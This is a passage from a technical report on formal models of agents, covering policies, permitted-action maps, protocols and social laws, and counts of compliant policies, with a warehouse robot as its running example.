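# Formal models of agents as mappings from perceptions to permitted actions

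## Percepts, actions and policies

In artificial intelligence, control theory and decision theory, an agent is anything that receives inputs from its surroundings and acts on those surroundings. The definition is deliberately broad, and in *Agents and Environments*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth (2023) count people, dogs, worms, lamps, corporations, robots and trading programs as agents. The standard formal model includes only what all of these share, which is the inputs the agent can receive (its percepts), the actions it can take, and a policy, or rule that picks an action for every percept or every sequence of percepts.

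Most work with this model is about which policy is best by some measure. A simple way to constrain an agent with the same concepts is to list the actions it may take for each percept. This list is a permitted-action map, and how much it can express depends on how percepts, actions and policies are defined.

Consider a robot that carries bins along the aisles of a warehouse. A percept is one input the agent can receive at one moment, and P is the set of all percepts. For the robot, P = {clear, person ahead, battery low}. Exactly one of the three arrives at each step, so if someone walks in front of the robot while its battery is low, the sensor software has to settle on one of the two. The set of actions is A = {go, wait, charge}: roll forward one bay, stand still for one step, or head for the charging dock. A policy for the robot can be as short as this:

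| Percept | Action |
|---|---|
| clear | go |
| person ahead | wait |
| battery low | charge |

Other ways of filling the right-hand column give other policies, and their number grows quickly with the number of percepts.

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) call the two sets together the interface between agent and environment, and require only that each set be finite and have at least two members. This definition does not require a body or a sensor. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) applies the same kind of interface to a language model and its user, with the user's possible messages as the percepts and the model's possible messages as the actions.

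### Once round the loop

The environment is whatever produces the next percept in response to the agent's actions. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), build it from a set of states, one of which is the starting state, and two functions. The transition function fₑ takes the current state and the agent's action and returns the next state. The perceptual filter fₚ takes a state and returns the percept that the agent receives in it. With xₜ for the state at time t, pₜ for the percept and aₜ for the action:

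xₜ₊₁ = fₑ(aₜ, xₜ)

pₜ = fₚ(xₜ)

For the warehouse, a state would record the robot's position, each worker's position and heading, and the remaining charge. If the robot starts in an empty aisle at 60% charge, the filter turns this state into the percept "clear". The policy in the table pairs "clear" with "go", so the robot rolls forward. The transition function then gives a new state, in which the robot is one bay further on with 59% charge and a worker has just come round the corner. The filter turns this state into "person ahead", the policy gives "wait", and the next cycle begins.

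The robot receives only a percept, not the full state. An empty aisle at 60% charge and an empty aisle at 35% both produce the percept "clear", so no policy can treat them differently based on that percept alone.

In Russell and Subramanian's version, the environment is deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. They chose this for ease of exposition, and none of their results depends significantly on it. The usual stochastic version is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a process in which the environment draws each new state from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and the action, then draws the percept from a distribution that depends on the new state. If each percept uniquely identifies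 the state, the process is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

A model can also leave out states. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, describes the environment as a function from everything that has happened so far, plus the latest action, to a probability distribution over the next percept. This loses nothing from the agent's side, because the agent interacts with the environment only through actions and percepts. The environment's inner workings may be arbitrarily complex, as *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out, but a designer can treat it as a device that samples the next percept.

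"Everything that has happened so far" is the history. After the robot's first three percepts it might read: clear, go, person ahead, wait, person ahead. In general a history has the form

h = p₀ a₀ p₁ a₁ … pₜ

and H is the set of all finite histories of this kind. Some authors put only the percepts into the history and leave out the actions, which turns out to matter less than one might expect. Authors also differ on who moves first. Abel, Bowling and colleagues let the agent open with an action, for convenience, and regard the choice as harmless. Majeed prefers to start with a percept, on the grounds that a real system seldom begins with an uninformed action, and treats the two conventions as logically equivalent. The robot follows Majeed's convention.

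### The agent function and the causal condition

Russell and Subramanian describe an agent by its agent function, a mapping from percept histories to actions. If P⁺ is the set of all finite, non-empty sequences of percepts, then

f: P⁺ → A, with aₜ = f(p₀, …, pₜ).

The agent may output a null action, for instance while it is still computing. Majeed likewise adds a "no-action" action wherever a problem needs one, so that the agent outputs something at every step. The robot's null action is "wait".

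Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has a nearly identical object called a policy. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) define an agent as a function from histories to probability distributions over actions, and note that others call this a history-based policy. "Policy" is the more common term and includes the agent function as a special case.

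Poole and Mackworth arrive at the same function from a different starting point. They begin with a percept trace, which assigns a percept to every time point, past, present and future, and a command trace, which does the same for the agent's commands. An agent maps each percept trace to a command trace. Because an agent has no access to its future percepts, Poole and Mackworth explicitly require this mapping to be causal, meaning that the command at time t may depend only on percepts up to and including time t. They call a causal mapping a transduction.

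It follows from the definition that a causal agent must do the same thing at time t on any two percept traces that agree up to time t, even if they diverge afterwards. The rule "wait if a person will be ahead at the next step" fails this test, because two traces can be identical up to time t and differ in the next percept. The rule "wait if a person was ahead at either of the last two steps" passes, as does any rule based on a forecast that the robot computes from percepts it already has.

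Russell and Subramanian's agent function meets the condition automatically, because its argument includes no percepts after pₜ. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) states a matching condition for the environment, which is that an action has no effect on observations made before it. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, illustrates both conditions with two machines that each read the tape the other writes. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it.

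Hutter also shows in a footnote that a deterministic policy does not need the agent's own past actions as an input, because they can be worked out from the policy and the percepts. The first action depends only on the first percept. The second depends on the first two percepts and the first action, which is already known, and later actions can be worked out in the same way. This is why Russell and Subramanian can define their function on percepts alone while Poole and Mackworth include past commands in the history, even though both definitions allow the same behaviours. The argument does not hold for policies that involve chance.

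### Function, program and machine

An agent function is a mathematical object, in effect a table with one row for every percept history. Something has to produce its outputs. Russell and Subramanian divide this something into a program and an architecture, meaning the machine that runs the program. The program takes in the current percept and has an internal state. The architecture M runs the program for a single time step, updates the internal state and puts out an action:

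M: L × I × P → I × A

where L is the set of programs the machine can run and I is the set of internal states. Now feed a program l on machine M every possible percept sequence and record what comes out. The record is the agent function that l implements on M, which Russell and Subramanian write as Agent(l, M).

Different programs can implement the same agent function. A lookup in a three-row table, a pair of if-statements and a trained neural network could all map clear to go, person ahead to wait and battery low to charge. One program can also implement different functions on different machines. A machine executes only a finite number of instructions in one time step, so a slow machine may output a null action when a fast one running the same program already has an answer. For some agent functions, no program on a given machine delivers every action on time. Russell and Subramanian warn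 that, because deliberation takes time, the action that follows a percept in a log may be a response to a much earlier one.

Programs that look like versions of one another can also implement different agent functions. In Poole and Mackworth's example, a household agent monitors the price of toilet paper and the number of rolls in stock. It orders 48 rolls when the price drops below 90% of its 20-day average and fewer than 60 rolls are left. Otherwise, it orders 12 if fewer than 12 are left, and none if there are more. One controller stores the last 20 prices and drops the oldest each day. Another, which is much easier to build, stores only a running estimate of the average and adjusts it a little with each new price. This estimate differs from the 20-day average because it gives recent prices more weight, so the two controllers would place different orders on some price histories.

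Russell and Subramanian are concerned first with what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all", and they give three reasons. This approach lets researchers treat planning and reasoning as means of finding the right action, not as ends. It leaves room for those who believe that systems can do the right thing without any planning or reasoning. It also leaves the designer free to divide the system into parts in different ways. The approach suits constraints on behaviour because whether the robot ever pairs "person ahead" with "go" depends only on its function, so the answer is the same for the lookup table and the neural network that implement it.

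### Kinds of policy

Policies differ in what they take as input and in whether chance plays a part. With Δ(A) for the set of probability distributions over the actions, the four basic types are:

| Kind | Type | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, deterministic | π: P → A | the three-row table above |
| Memoryless, stochastic | π: P → Δ(A) | at clear, go with probability 0.95 and charge with probability 0.05 |
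| History-based, deterministic | π: H → A | wait at person ahead, but charge at the third person ahead in a row |
| History-based, stochastic | π: H → Δ(A) | at the first clear, toss a coin between go and wait; at every later clear, repeat whatever came up |

A memoryless policy is a history-based policy that depends only on the current percept. Similarly, a deterministic policy is a stochastic policy that puts all the probability on a single action.

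Terminology varies. Bovy and colleagues use "time-dependent Markovian" for a policy that takes the last percept and the current time step, with the type {0, …, T−1} × P → Δ(A) for a task of T steps, and "stationary" for one that takes only the last percept. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes a similar distinction between Markovian and stationary policies. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) calls policies memoryless even if they change from one time step to the next. A robot that charges at every hundredth step, whatever it perceives, is memoryless in that sense. From here on, this report uses "memoryless" in a stricter sense, which excludes such a robot because it needs a clock.

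History-based policies can do more than memoryless ones, and in a POMDP the best policy generally depends on the whole history. For example, three person-ahead percepts in a row suggest to the robot that the aisle is blocked, but a memoryless policy cannot distinguish the third from the first. However, histories keep growing. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* gives this as its reason for using policies that depend only on the current observation, which may fall short of the best policy but scale well, are simple to implement and behave predictably.

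Between the two extremes lies a policy with a limited memory. Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out that real agents run on computers of finite capacity and cannot store histories of arbitrary length, so they carry a summary. If M now stands for a finite set of memory states, such an agent consists of a starting memory state and two functions:

u: M × A × P → M, which updates the memory after each action and percept

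π: M → Δ(A), which picks the action from the memory

Five memory states are enough for the robot that gives up on a blocked aisle: clear, low, ahead once, ahead twice, and ahead three times or more. Each person-ahead percept moves the memory one step through the last three states, and either of the other percepts resets it to clear or low. The policy maps the five states to go, charge, wait, wait and charge respectively, so a table of five rows covers histories of every length. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) notes that a policy of this kind includes the update rule as well as the choice of action, whereas a purely history-based policy leaves the update implicit because the update only appends the latest entry to a list.

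A policy that involves chance may need its own past actions as input. In the last row of the table of policy types, the robot tosses a coin at its first clear percept and repeats the result from then on. Over two clear percepts it will go twice or wait twice, each with probability one half. If its policy took only percepts as input, it could still give go and wait equal odds each time, but the two draws would be independent, and half the time the robot would do one thing and then the other. To repeat the first result, the policy needs that result as an input, and Hutter's substitution cannot supply it because the percepts do not determine how the coin lands.

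Chance can also enter through what Bovy and colleagues call a mixed policy, a probability distribution over deterministic policies. The agent draws one policy before it starts and follows it throughout. For the same robot, tossing a coin at the outset between "always go at clear" and "always wait at clear" is a mixed policy. It produces the same behaviour as the history-based policy in the table, which tosses at the first clear and then consults the record. Bovy and colleagues cite a general result that, when the number of steps is finite, every mixed policy has an equivalent that randomises step by step and produces the same distribution over histories in every POMDP. The result relies on histories that contain the agent's own actions, and the robot example shows that it fails for memoryless policies.

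### Percepts that never arrive

A policy is a function on all of P, or all of H, so it has an entry even for inputs that the agent may never receive. An earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, puts it as "what the agent should do under all contingencies". Suppose the robot works only at night in an empty building, so it never receives the percept person ahead. Two policies that differ only in that row, one with wait and one with go, will produce identical logs for years. They are still different policies, and they will produce different actions if the robot is moved to a day shift and meets someone.

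Abel and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, call a history realizable for an agent and an environment if it occurs with non-zero probability when the two interact. A history can be unrealizable because the environment never produces one of the percepts in it, as in the empty warehouse, or because the agent never takes one of the actions in it. For example, a robot that always charges at battery low will never have a history in which battery low is followed by go.

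Game theorists have thought hardest about histories that an agent's own choices rule out. They call a policy a strategy. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, use a small game in which player 1 first chooses A or B. B ends the game. After A, player 2 may end the game or choose C, and after C player 1 chooses between E and F. Player 1 has four strategies: AE, AF, BE and BF. The definition counts BE and BF separately, even though a player who opens with B never gets to choose between E and F. Osborne and Rubinstein concede that a strategy in this sense is not what one would naturally call a plan of action, because people don't plan for situations that their own plan rules out.

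Osborne and Rubinstein also describe a reduced strategy, which specifies actions only after histories consistent with the player's own earlier choices, so BE and BF become a single strategy, B. Reduced strategies are enough for Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching strategy alone, because it depends only on the outcome the strategies produce, and the extra actions in a full strategy do not affect that outcome. Those actions are needed for subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter standard that requires each player's strategy to be optimal after every history, including those that play never reaches. Whether player 2 should choose C depends on what player 1 would do next, even if player 1 is never going to open with A. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest reading the extra actions as the other players' beliefs about what player 1 would do after departing from the plan. They note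 that this reading makes it awkward to speak of a player choosing a strategy, since people do not ordinarily choose what others believe about them.

The robot has no opponents, so its surplus entries have to be read more simply, as a record of what it would do if it received those inputs. It could receive them by accident. If a technician overrides the controls and drives the robot past the dock on a low battery, the robot has a history that its own policy would never have produced. From the next percept on, a history-based policy has to supply an action for that history.

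## Actions an agent can take and actions it may take

A policy has one action for each percept. A constraint usually leaves the agent some choice, so it has a set of actions for each percept instead. A permitted-action map K is a function that gives every percept p a non-empty set K(p) of permitted actions:

K: P → 2ᴬ \ {∅}

where 2ᴬ is the set of all subsets of A, and ∅ is the empty set. The warehouse robot could have this map:

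| Percept | Permitted actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| clear | go, wait, charge | nothing is in the way |
| person ahead | wait | going and charging both move the robot |
| battery low | wait, charge | rolling on could strand the robot far from the dock |

A deterministic, memoryless policy π is compliant if π(p) is in K(p) for every percept p. The robot's original policy (go at clear, wait at person ahead, charge at battery low) is one of six such policies, where six is the product of the sizes of the three sets. A policy that picks "go" at battery low is not compliant, even if the battery never runs low. A stochastic policy is compliant if it puts all its probability on permitted actions, and a history-based policy is compliant if, after every history, it picks an action permitted for the latest percept.

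A robot that waits at every percept also complies with this map, even though it never delivers a bin. K limits what the robot may do at each step but does not require it to achieve anything.

### Available, permitted and recommended actions

"The actions at p" can mean the actions the agent can take, those a rule allows, or those somebody recommends as good enough. These senses differ in whether the agent can do something else and whether doing so breaks a rule. If the robot's drive motor has burnt out, "go" is unavailable, and no policy can make the robot roll forward. If a rule forbids "go" at the percept "person ahead", the robot can still roll forward, but doing so breaks the rule. If a dispatcher recommends charging during quiet periods, a robot that keeps working breaks no rule, though it may perform worse later in the day.

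If A(p) is the set of actions available at percept p, a permitted-action map K must satisfy K(p) ⊆ A(p). All three of the robot's actions are available at every percept, so A(p) is always A.

*Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) deals with systems that recommend actions to a person, such as a doctor choosing between treatments. An ordinary policy gives the doctor a single treatment for each state of the patient. Milani Fard and Pineau assign each state a non-empty subset of the available actions, chosen so that the outcome stays close to the best achievable whichever one the doctor picks. The doctor can then choose among them based on side effects or on facts about the patient that the model lacks. A doctor who chooses a treatment outside the set loses the guarantee but has not done anything forbidden.

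A map from states to sets of recommended actions has the same mathematical form as a map from states to sets of permitted actions, and the terms for them overlap. Milani Fard and Pineau use "allowed" both for the actions the agent can choose from in a state and for the smaller set that their system suggests. Readers of this literature therefore have to check which set "allowed actions" refers to.

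Rules also have gaps. *APIA* (Meyer and Inclezan, 2021) describes a design for agents that plan their actions under a rulebook. An action is strongly compliant if the rulebook implies that it is permitted, non-compliant if the rulebook implies that it is not permitted, and weakly compliant if the rulebook implies neither. A permitted-action map has no middle category. Suppose the warehouse rulebook permits waiting in response to the perception "person ahead", forbids going, and does not mention charging. Whoever turns the rulebook into a map has to choose between {wait} and {wait, charge} for that perception.

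### Protocols and social laws

Researchers on distributed systems, in which several machines act on partial information, call the same object a "protocol". In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) define a protocol for an agent as a function from the agent's local states to non-empty sets of actions. The local state contains all the information the agent has at a given moment. It could be the latest percept, the contents of a memory, or the whole history. If it is the latest percept, the protocol is a permitted-action map. If every set has exactly one member, the protocol is deterministic and amounts to a policy.

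The agent performs only one action from the set at each step, and the protocol does not specify which one or how often the agent chooses each. The probabilistic protocols in *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) specify how likely each action is by giving each local state a probability distribution over actions, as a stochastic policy does. The distribution determines the set of actions with positive probability, but different distributions can have the same set.

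Fagin and colleagues also give the environment a protocol. In one of their examples, a sender transmits a bit over an unreliable channel until it receives an acknowledgement, and at each step the environment can deliver or lose whatever the two sides send. The environment's protocol specifies what might happen, not what anyone has permitted, and a proof that the system works has to cover every possibility. Similarly, a proof about a permitted-action map has to hold for every compliant policy.

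One protocol is a restriction of another if, at every local state, its set of actions is a subset of the other's. Fagin and colleagues define this relation for the environment's protocols, but it also applies to permitted-action maps. Every policy that complies with the stricter map also complies with the more lenient one.

Maps of this kind can also coordinate several agents. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, consider mobile robots that share a space but have different programmers. A central controller is often impractical, and robots that negotiate at every encounter could spend most of their time negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz propose a social law, which forbids certain actions to every robot in advance. For instance, if all robots keep to the right, none will meet head-on.

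They use a grid of n × n cells, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. Their simplest traffic law sends every robot along one fixed loop through all the cells, without stopping. This prevents collisions even if the robots have no sensors, but it leaves each robot exactly one permitted action at a time, and a trip to a nearby cell can take on the order of n² steps. A more elaborate law requires robots that can perceive others one cell away. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and regulates movement inside each block. Robots can still plan their own routes under this law. When there are few robots compared with the size of the grid, a trip that would take a lone robot t steps takes about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes roughly three times as long as in an empty warehouse.

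In the general model, a social law is a list of pairs (a, φ), with at most one pair for each action a, where φ is the condition under which the law forbids a. An action is permitted in a state unless its condition holds in that state. A policy that complies with the law is called a "legal plan". A law that forbade all movement would prevent every collision but keep agents from getting anywhere, so Shoham and Tennenholtz also require a law to be useful. They designate some states as focal, such as being at the dock or at a loading bay, and call a law useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is guaranteed to take it to any other focal state. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with.

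Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of states. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove this by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into the design of a law. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. In the translation, an agent has to pass through one state per clause. Each state has three actions, one for each part of the clause, and the action for x moves the agent on only if the law forbids the action for "not x". If a law gets the agent to the last state, the actions that move it on therefore never include both x and "not x", and making the parts they stand for true satisfies every clause.

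Shoham and Tennenholtz do not regard the result as entirely negative, because the designer needs to solve the problem only once, before the agents start work. They also identify easier cases. For example, a useful law can be found in polynomial time when an agent's state consists of a few components, such as location, orientation and arm position, each with a fixed number of settings and each affected by only a fixed number of laws. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for useful laws that constrain the agents as little as possible, so that each agent keeps the most flexibility if its goals or abilities change.

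### When two rules leave nothing

Rules usually come from several people, and each rule may be reasonable on its own. Suppose the warehouse's safety officer forbids the robot to move while a person is ahead, which leaves {wait}. The fire officer, worried about blocked escape routes, forbids the robot to stand still in an aisle, which on its own leaves {go, charge}. With both rules in force, the robot has no permitted action when a person is ahead.

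The robot then has no compliant policy, even if it works at night and never meets anyone. An empty set of permitted actions for one perception rules out every policy, including those that choose permitted actions for both "clear" and "battery low".

Most definitions avoid the problem by requiring non-empty sets. Fagin and colleagues require them, as do Milani Fard and Pineau. Shi's *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) does too, giving each agent in each state a set of available actions and a non-empty subset of permitted ones. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025), Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues use permissive policies, which come from the automated design of controllers and can map a state to any set of actions, including the empty set. Chakraborty and colleagues also note that a policy is usually partial, with no entry for states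 that the system cannot reach.

If permitted sets must be non-empty, the two officers' combined rules do not define a permitted-action map until somebody changes them. One remedy is to rank the rules. The rule language that Meyer and Inclezan build on has rules that hold "normally" and statements that one such rule takes precedence over another. If the safety rule takes precedence, the robot waits. The warehouse could also give the robot a new action that satisfies both officers, such as pulling into a side bay. Or it could keep the robot out of situations in which the rules conflict. That requires looking more than one step ahead, which a later section on safe maps covers.

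### Rules about what the agent cannot perceive

Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that a law against dropping litter in public places assumes that people can recognise litter and public places. A permitted-action map makes this assumption explicit because it takes a percept as input, whereas many rules are about the state of the world.

Let R(x) be the set of actions that a rule permits in world state x. Since the robot treats all states with the same percept fₚ(x) alike, it can be sure of obeying the rule only if it sticks to actions that the rule permits in every one of them:

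K(p) = ⋂ { R(x) : fₚ(x) = p }

Suppose a rule forbids the robot to roll forward with less than 40% charge. At 60% the rule permits all three actions, and at 35% it permits only waiting and charging. An empty aisle produces the percept "clear" at both charge levels, so a robot that relies on this percept alone may take only the actions in the intersection of the two sets, {wait, charge}. It is therefore never permitted to roll forward, even when its charge is above 40%.

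Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proves the general principle behind this intersection and calls it the knowledge of preconditions principle. If a condition must hold whenever an agent performs some action, then whenever the agent performs that action, it must know that the condition holds. Here, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation in which the agent would have the same local state. By this definition, even the switch of a bedside lamp, when it is off, knows that the lamp is not lit.

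The proof assumes that the agent's local state determines whether it performs the action. Suppose the agent performs the action without knowing that the condition holds. Then there is another possible situation, with the same local state, in which the condition is false. Since the local state is the same, the agent performs the action there too, which contradicts the assumption that the condition always holds when it acts. The intersection rule follows when the condition is "the rule permits this action in the current state".

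Moses gives the example of a bank whose cash machines may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it refuses her. Paying her would not break the bank's rule, which depends only on her balance. But the machine would be in the same local state if her account were empty, so a machine that pays her would also pay customers it should refuse.

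The intersection can be empty even if the rule permits something in every state. Suppose the bank also requires its machines to pay every customer who has enough money. For any given account, either paying or refusing is right, but a machine whose connection is down can't tell which. Either action might break a requirement, so neither is certain to satisfy both. Ranking the requirements would determine what the machine does, but some customers would still get the wrong response.

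Better information enlarges the permitted sets. A battery gauge would split "clear" into several percepts, and the robot would be permitted to go at the higher readings. Memory can do the same, as another of Moses's examples shows. Four agents in a row each hold a number, and the first has to print the largest number and nothing else. The first agent holds 75 and receives a message that its neighbour holds 100. It may not print 100 yet, because an agent further along might hold 150. Now suppose the first agent has a clock, all agents start together, each message takes one tick, and agents pass on only numbers larger than any they have already sent. If no further message has arrived by the third tick, no larger number exists, and the first agent may print 100.

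What an agent knows also depends on which situations can occur, and these depend partly on its own policy. Suppose the robot starts with a full battery, uses 1% per move, and counts its moves so that it is always back at the dock within sixty. It is then never in an aisle at 35%, so choosing "go" when it perceives "clear" never breaks the 40% rule. The intersection of permitted actions over every state that produces "clear" still excludes "go", because it includes low-battery states that this robot never reaches. Leaving those states out gives the robot more freedom, but the guarantee then depends on the robot having followed the policy from the start. It fails if a technician drives the robot around for an hour and then switches it back to automatic.

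Game theory has a similar requirement for available actions. A card player cannot distinguish between positions that differ only in an opponent's hidden cards, and the standard model of such games groups these positions into an information set. The player must have the same moves available at every position in the set, since otherwise the player could use the available moves to tell positions apart. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* handles availability with a separate condition. It calls a protocol appropriate if the protocol can generate only actions that are possible in the current global state, which is the combined state of all the players.

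A difference in what is permitted need not reveal anything in this way. The robot can roll forward at 60% and at 35%, and nothing in its percept indicates that the rule forbids it in one case. But if a light the robot could see turned red whenever its charge fell below 40%, the percept would include the information the rule depends on.

### Deleting, penalising and replacing actions

A designer who wants an agent to obey a permitted-action map can delete the forbidden actions from the agent's options, penalise them, or substitute a default action whenever the agent picks one. The three methods can produce the same behaviour when a good permitted action is available, but they produce different behaviour when every option is bad.

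Deletion treats a forbidden action as if it were unavailable. Meyer and Inclezan report that the architecture they extend could represent rules only in this way, so its agents either ignored a rule entirely or obeyed it blindly, even when obeying was harmful. The advantage of deletion is that the agent never weighs a forbidden action against its goals. The disadvantage is that rules can delete every action, as the two officers' rules do at person ahead. The planner then has no action to return, but the robot is still in the aisle. If the software outputs nothing and the wheels stop, the robot is in effect waiting, which the fire officer has forbidden.

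A penalty keeps every action available but lowers the score of the forbidden ones. Suppose moving towards a person subtracts 50 points from the robot's score and an ordinary delivery adds 5. The robot waits. If a rush order adds 60, the robot goes, because the reward outweighs the penalty. Penalties also give an answer when every action is forbidden. If waiting blocks the aisle and subtracts 10 points, while moving towards a person subtracts 50, the robot waits. This works only if the designer has set the penalties with such comparisons in mind. If every violation carries the same penalty, the penalties do not help the robot choose between them.

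A filter between the policy and the wheels can pass on permitted actions and replace all others with a default action, such as "wait". If the default is permitted at every percept, the robot's behaviour complies with the map whatever its policy picks. "Wait" is permitted at every percept in the robot's original map, but not once the fire officer's rule applies. The filter will still substitute "wait" where waiting is forbidden. This violation is predictable, but nobody has checked whether it is the least harmful one available.

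An agent's natural default is to do nothing, but Shoham and Tennenholtz note that a social law may prohibit even this null action in some states. Their simplest traffic law prohibits it everywhere, since a robot that stopped on the loop could be hit by the one behind it.

Another way out, proposed by Meyer and Inclezan, is to rank plans by how well they comply. The person in charge of an agent can have it prefer plans that certainly comply and accept plans that possibly comply only if no plan certainly does. Their system also ignores past violations when it assesses a new plan, so an agent that once had only non-compliant actions available can go back to looking for compliant ones.

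### Ensuring and admitting

When several agents act at once, the outcome of one agent's action may depend on what the others do. Shi illustrates this with a small factory and a large new one on the same river. The small factory, which is upstream, can dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant per day, and the fish die if the two together dump more than 100 grams. Dumping 20 grams from the large factory ensures that the fish survive, because the total is then at most 80. Dumping 60 grams only admits of their survival, because they die if the small factory dumps more than 40.

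Now suppose the city permits the large factory to dump any amount "as long as the fish is not killed". If this covers every amount that leaves it possible for the fish to survive, the limit is 100 grams. If it covers only amounts that ensure the fish survives, the limit is 40. Under the first reading, the large factory could dump 100 grams and the small one 60, which would kill the fish even though the large factory had obeyed the regulation.

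An action ensures an outcome exactly when it does not admit of the opposite outcome. With a single agent and a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible result, so ensuring and admitting coincide. Shi combines the distinction with two senses of permission, a strong one that covers every action of a certain kind and a weak one that requires only a single permitted action of that kind:

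| Form of permission | What it requires of the permitted set |
|---|---|
| Strong permission to ensure | It contains every available action that ensures the outcome |
| Strong permission to admit | It contains every available action that admits of the outcome |
| Weak permission to ensure | It contains at least one action that ensures the outcome |
| Weak permission to admit | It contains at least one action that admits of the outcome |

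The weak forms matter when something else, such as a contract, determines which actions are permitted. If a contract obliges the large factory to dump at least 30 grams, the factory can still ensure that the fish survive by dumping 35. If the contract requires at least 50, no permitted amount ensures their survival, although some leave it possible. Shi proves that, when there are at least two agents, none of the four forms can be defined in terms of the other three.

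A safety rule usually aims to guarantee that every permitted action ensures the outcome. None of the four permissions does this by itself. Even a strong permission to ensure only permits the safe amounts, without forbidding unsafe ones. The guarantee can be expressed by denying a weak permission, as in "the factory has no permitted action that admits of the fish dying."

Requiring such a guarantee from each agent separately can leave the agents with no permitted actions. Suppose both factories were able to dump 120 grams. Neither could then ensure the fish's survival, even by dumping nothing, because the other could kill the fish on its own. If the city capped both factories at 50 grams, and both obeyed, every amount up to the cap would ensure survival. The model of Shoham and Tennenholtz accounts for this by making the possible results of an action depend on the law in force as well as on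 the state and the action. It assumes that every agent obeys, but a single factory that ignored its cap could kill the fish. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open how vulnerable such a society is to agents that disobey.

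## How many policies there are

A deterministic, memoryless policy has one entry for each percept, and the action in one row of the table puts no limit on the action in another. With |A| actions and |P| percepts there are therefore

|A|^|P|

such policies. For the warehouse robot this is 3³ = 27. A permitted-action map K leaves |K(p)| choices at percept p, so the number of compliant policies is the product of the sizes of the permitted sets:

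N = ∏ |K(p)|, over all p in P

The robot's map gives 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 compliant policies out of 27. If any permitted set is empty, the product is zero.

In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) give the same product for systems that recommend several medical treatments for each state of a patient. But when they measure how much choice a system leaves, they add the sizes of the sets. For the robot, the sum and the product both happen to be 6. A map with two permitted actions at each of three percepts also has a sum of 6, but it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 compliant policies.

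Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes it possible to say how much each rule removes. The base-2 logarithm of the number of policies is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single one out, and its unit is the bit. A permitted set of size |K(p)| removes log₂(|A| / |K(p)|) bits:

| Percept | Permitted actions | Bits left | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 3 of 3 | 1.585 | 0 |
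| person ahead | 1 of 3 | 0 | 1.585 |
| battery low | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.585 |
| all three | | 2.585 | 2.170 |

The bits removed by rules for different percepts add up to the same total in whatever order the rules are imposed. Successive prohibitions at the same percept remove different amounts. Forbidding one of three actions removes 0.585 bits, forbidding a second removes 1 bit, and forbidding the third leaves no policy.

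### Policies that depend on the history

A history-based policy has an entry for every history, so its table is much longer. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) represents such a policy as a tree. Each node is labeled with an action, and each branch below it is labeled with a percept that may follow. The agent starts at the root and moves down one branch per percept.

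Take an agent with two actions and two percepts that acts three times, and suppose, as is common in work on planning, that it takes its first action before any percept arrives. The tree has one node for the first action, two for the second and four for the third, so it has seven nodes. Each can carry either action, which makes 2⁷ = 128 policies. In general, if h now stands for the number of steps (the horizon) and there are at least two percepts, the number of deterministic policies is

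|A|^((|P|^h − 1) / (|P| − 1))

The exponent grows exponentially with the horizon. In the example with two actions and two percepts, there are 32,768 policies for four steps and more than two billion for five.

The robot receives a percept before it first acts, so it needs one tree for each possible first percept, and the exponent is |P| times as large. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the matching sum, b + b² + … + b^T, for the number of histories that one fixed policy can generate in T steps when b observations can follow an action. Over three steps the robot can have 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 percept histories, and so 3³⁹ policies, or about 4 × 10¹⁸. Each of the three percepts comes last in 13 of those histories, so 6¹³ policies comply with the map, which is about 13 billion, or one in 310 million. The rules remove 13 times as many bits here as the 2.170 they removed from the three-row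 table.

### Entries that a policy rules out for itself

Some papers report far larger numbers for the same problem. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) studies teams of agents that each receive their own percepts and cannot see what the others perceive or do. It begins with policies that take as input the agent's own past actions as well as its percepts. At step t, counting from zero, there are (|A| · |P|)^t possible histories of actions and percepts. With two actions, two percepts and three steps, this makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories instead of seven, and 2²¹ = 2,097,152 policies instead of 128.

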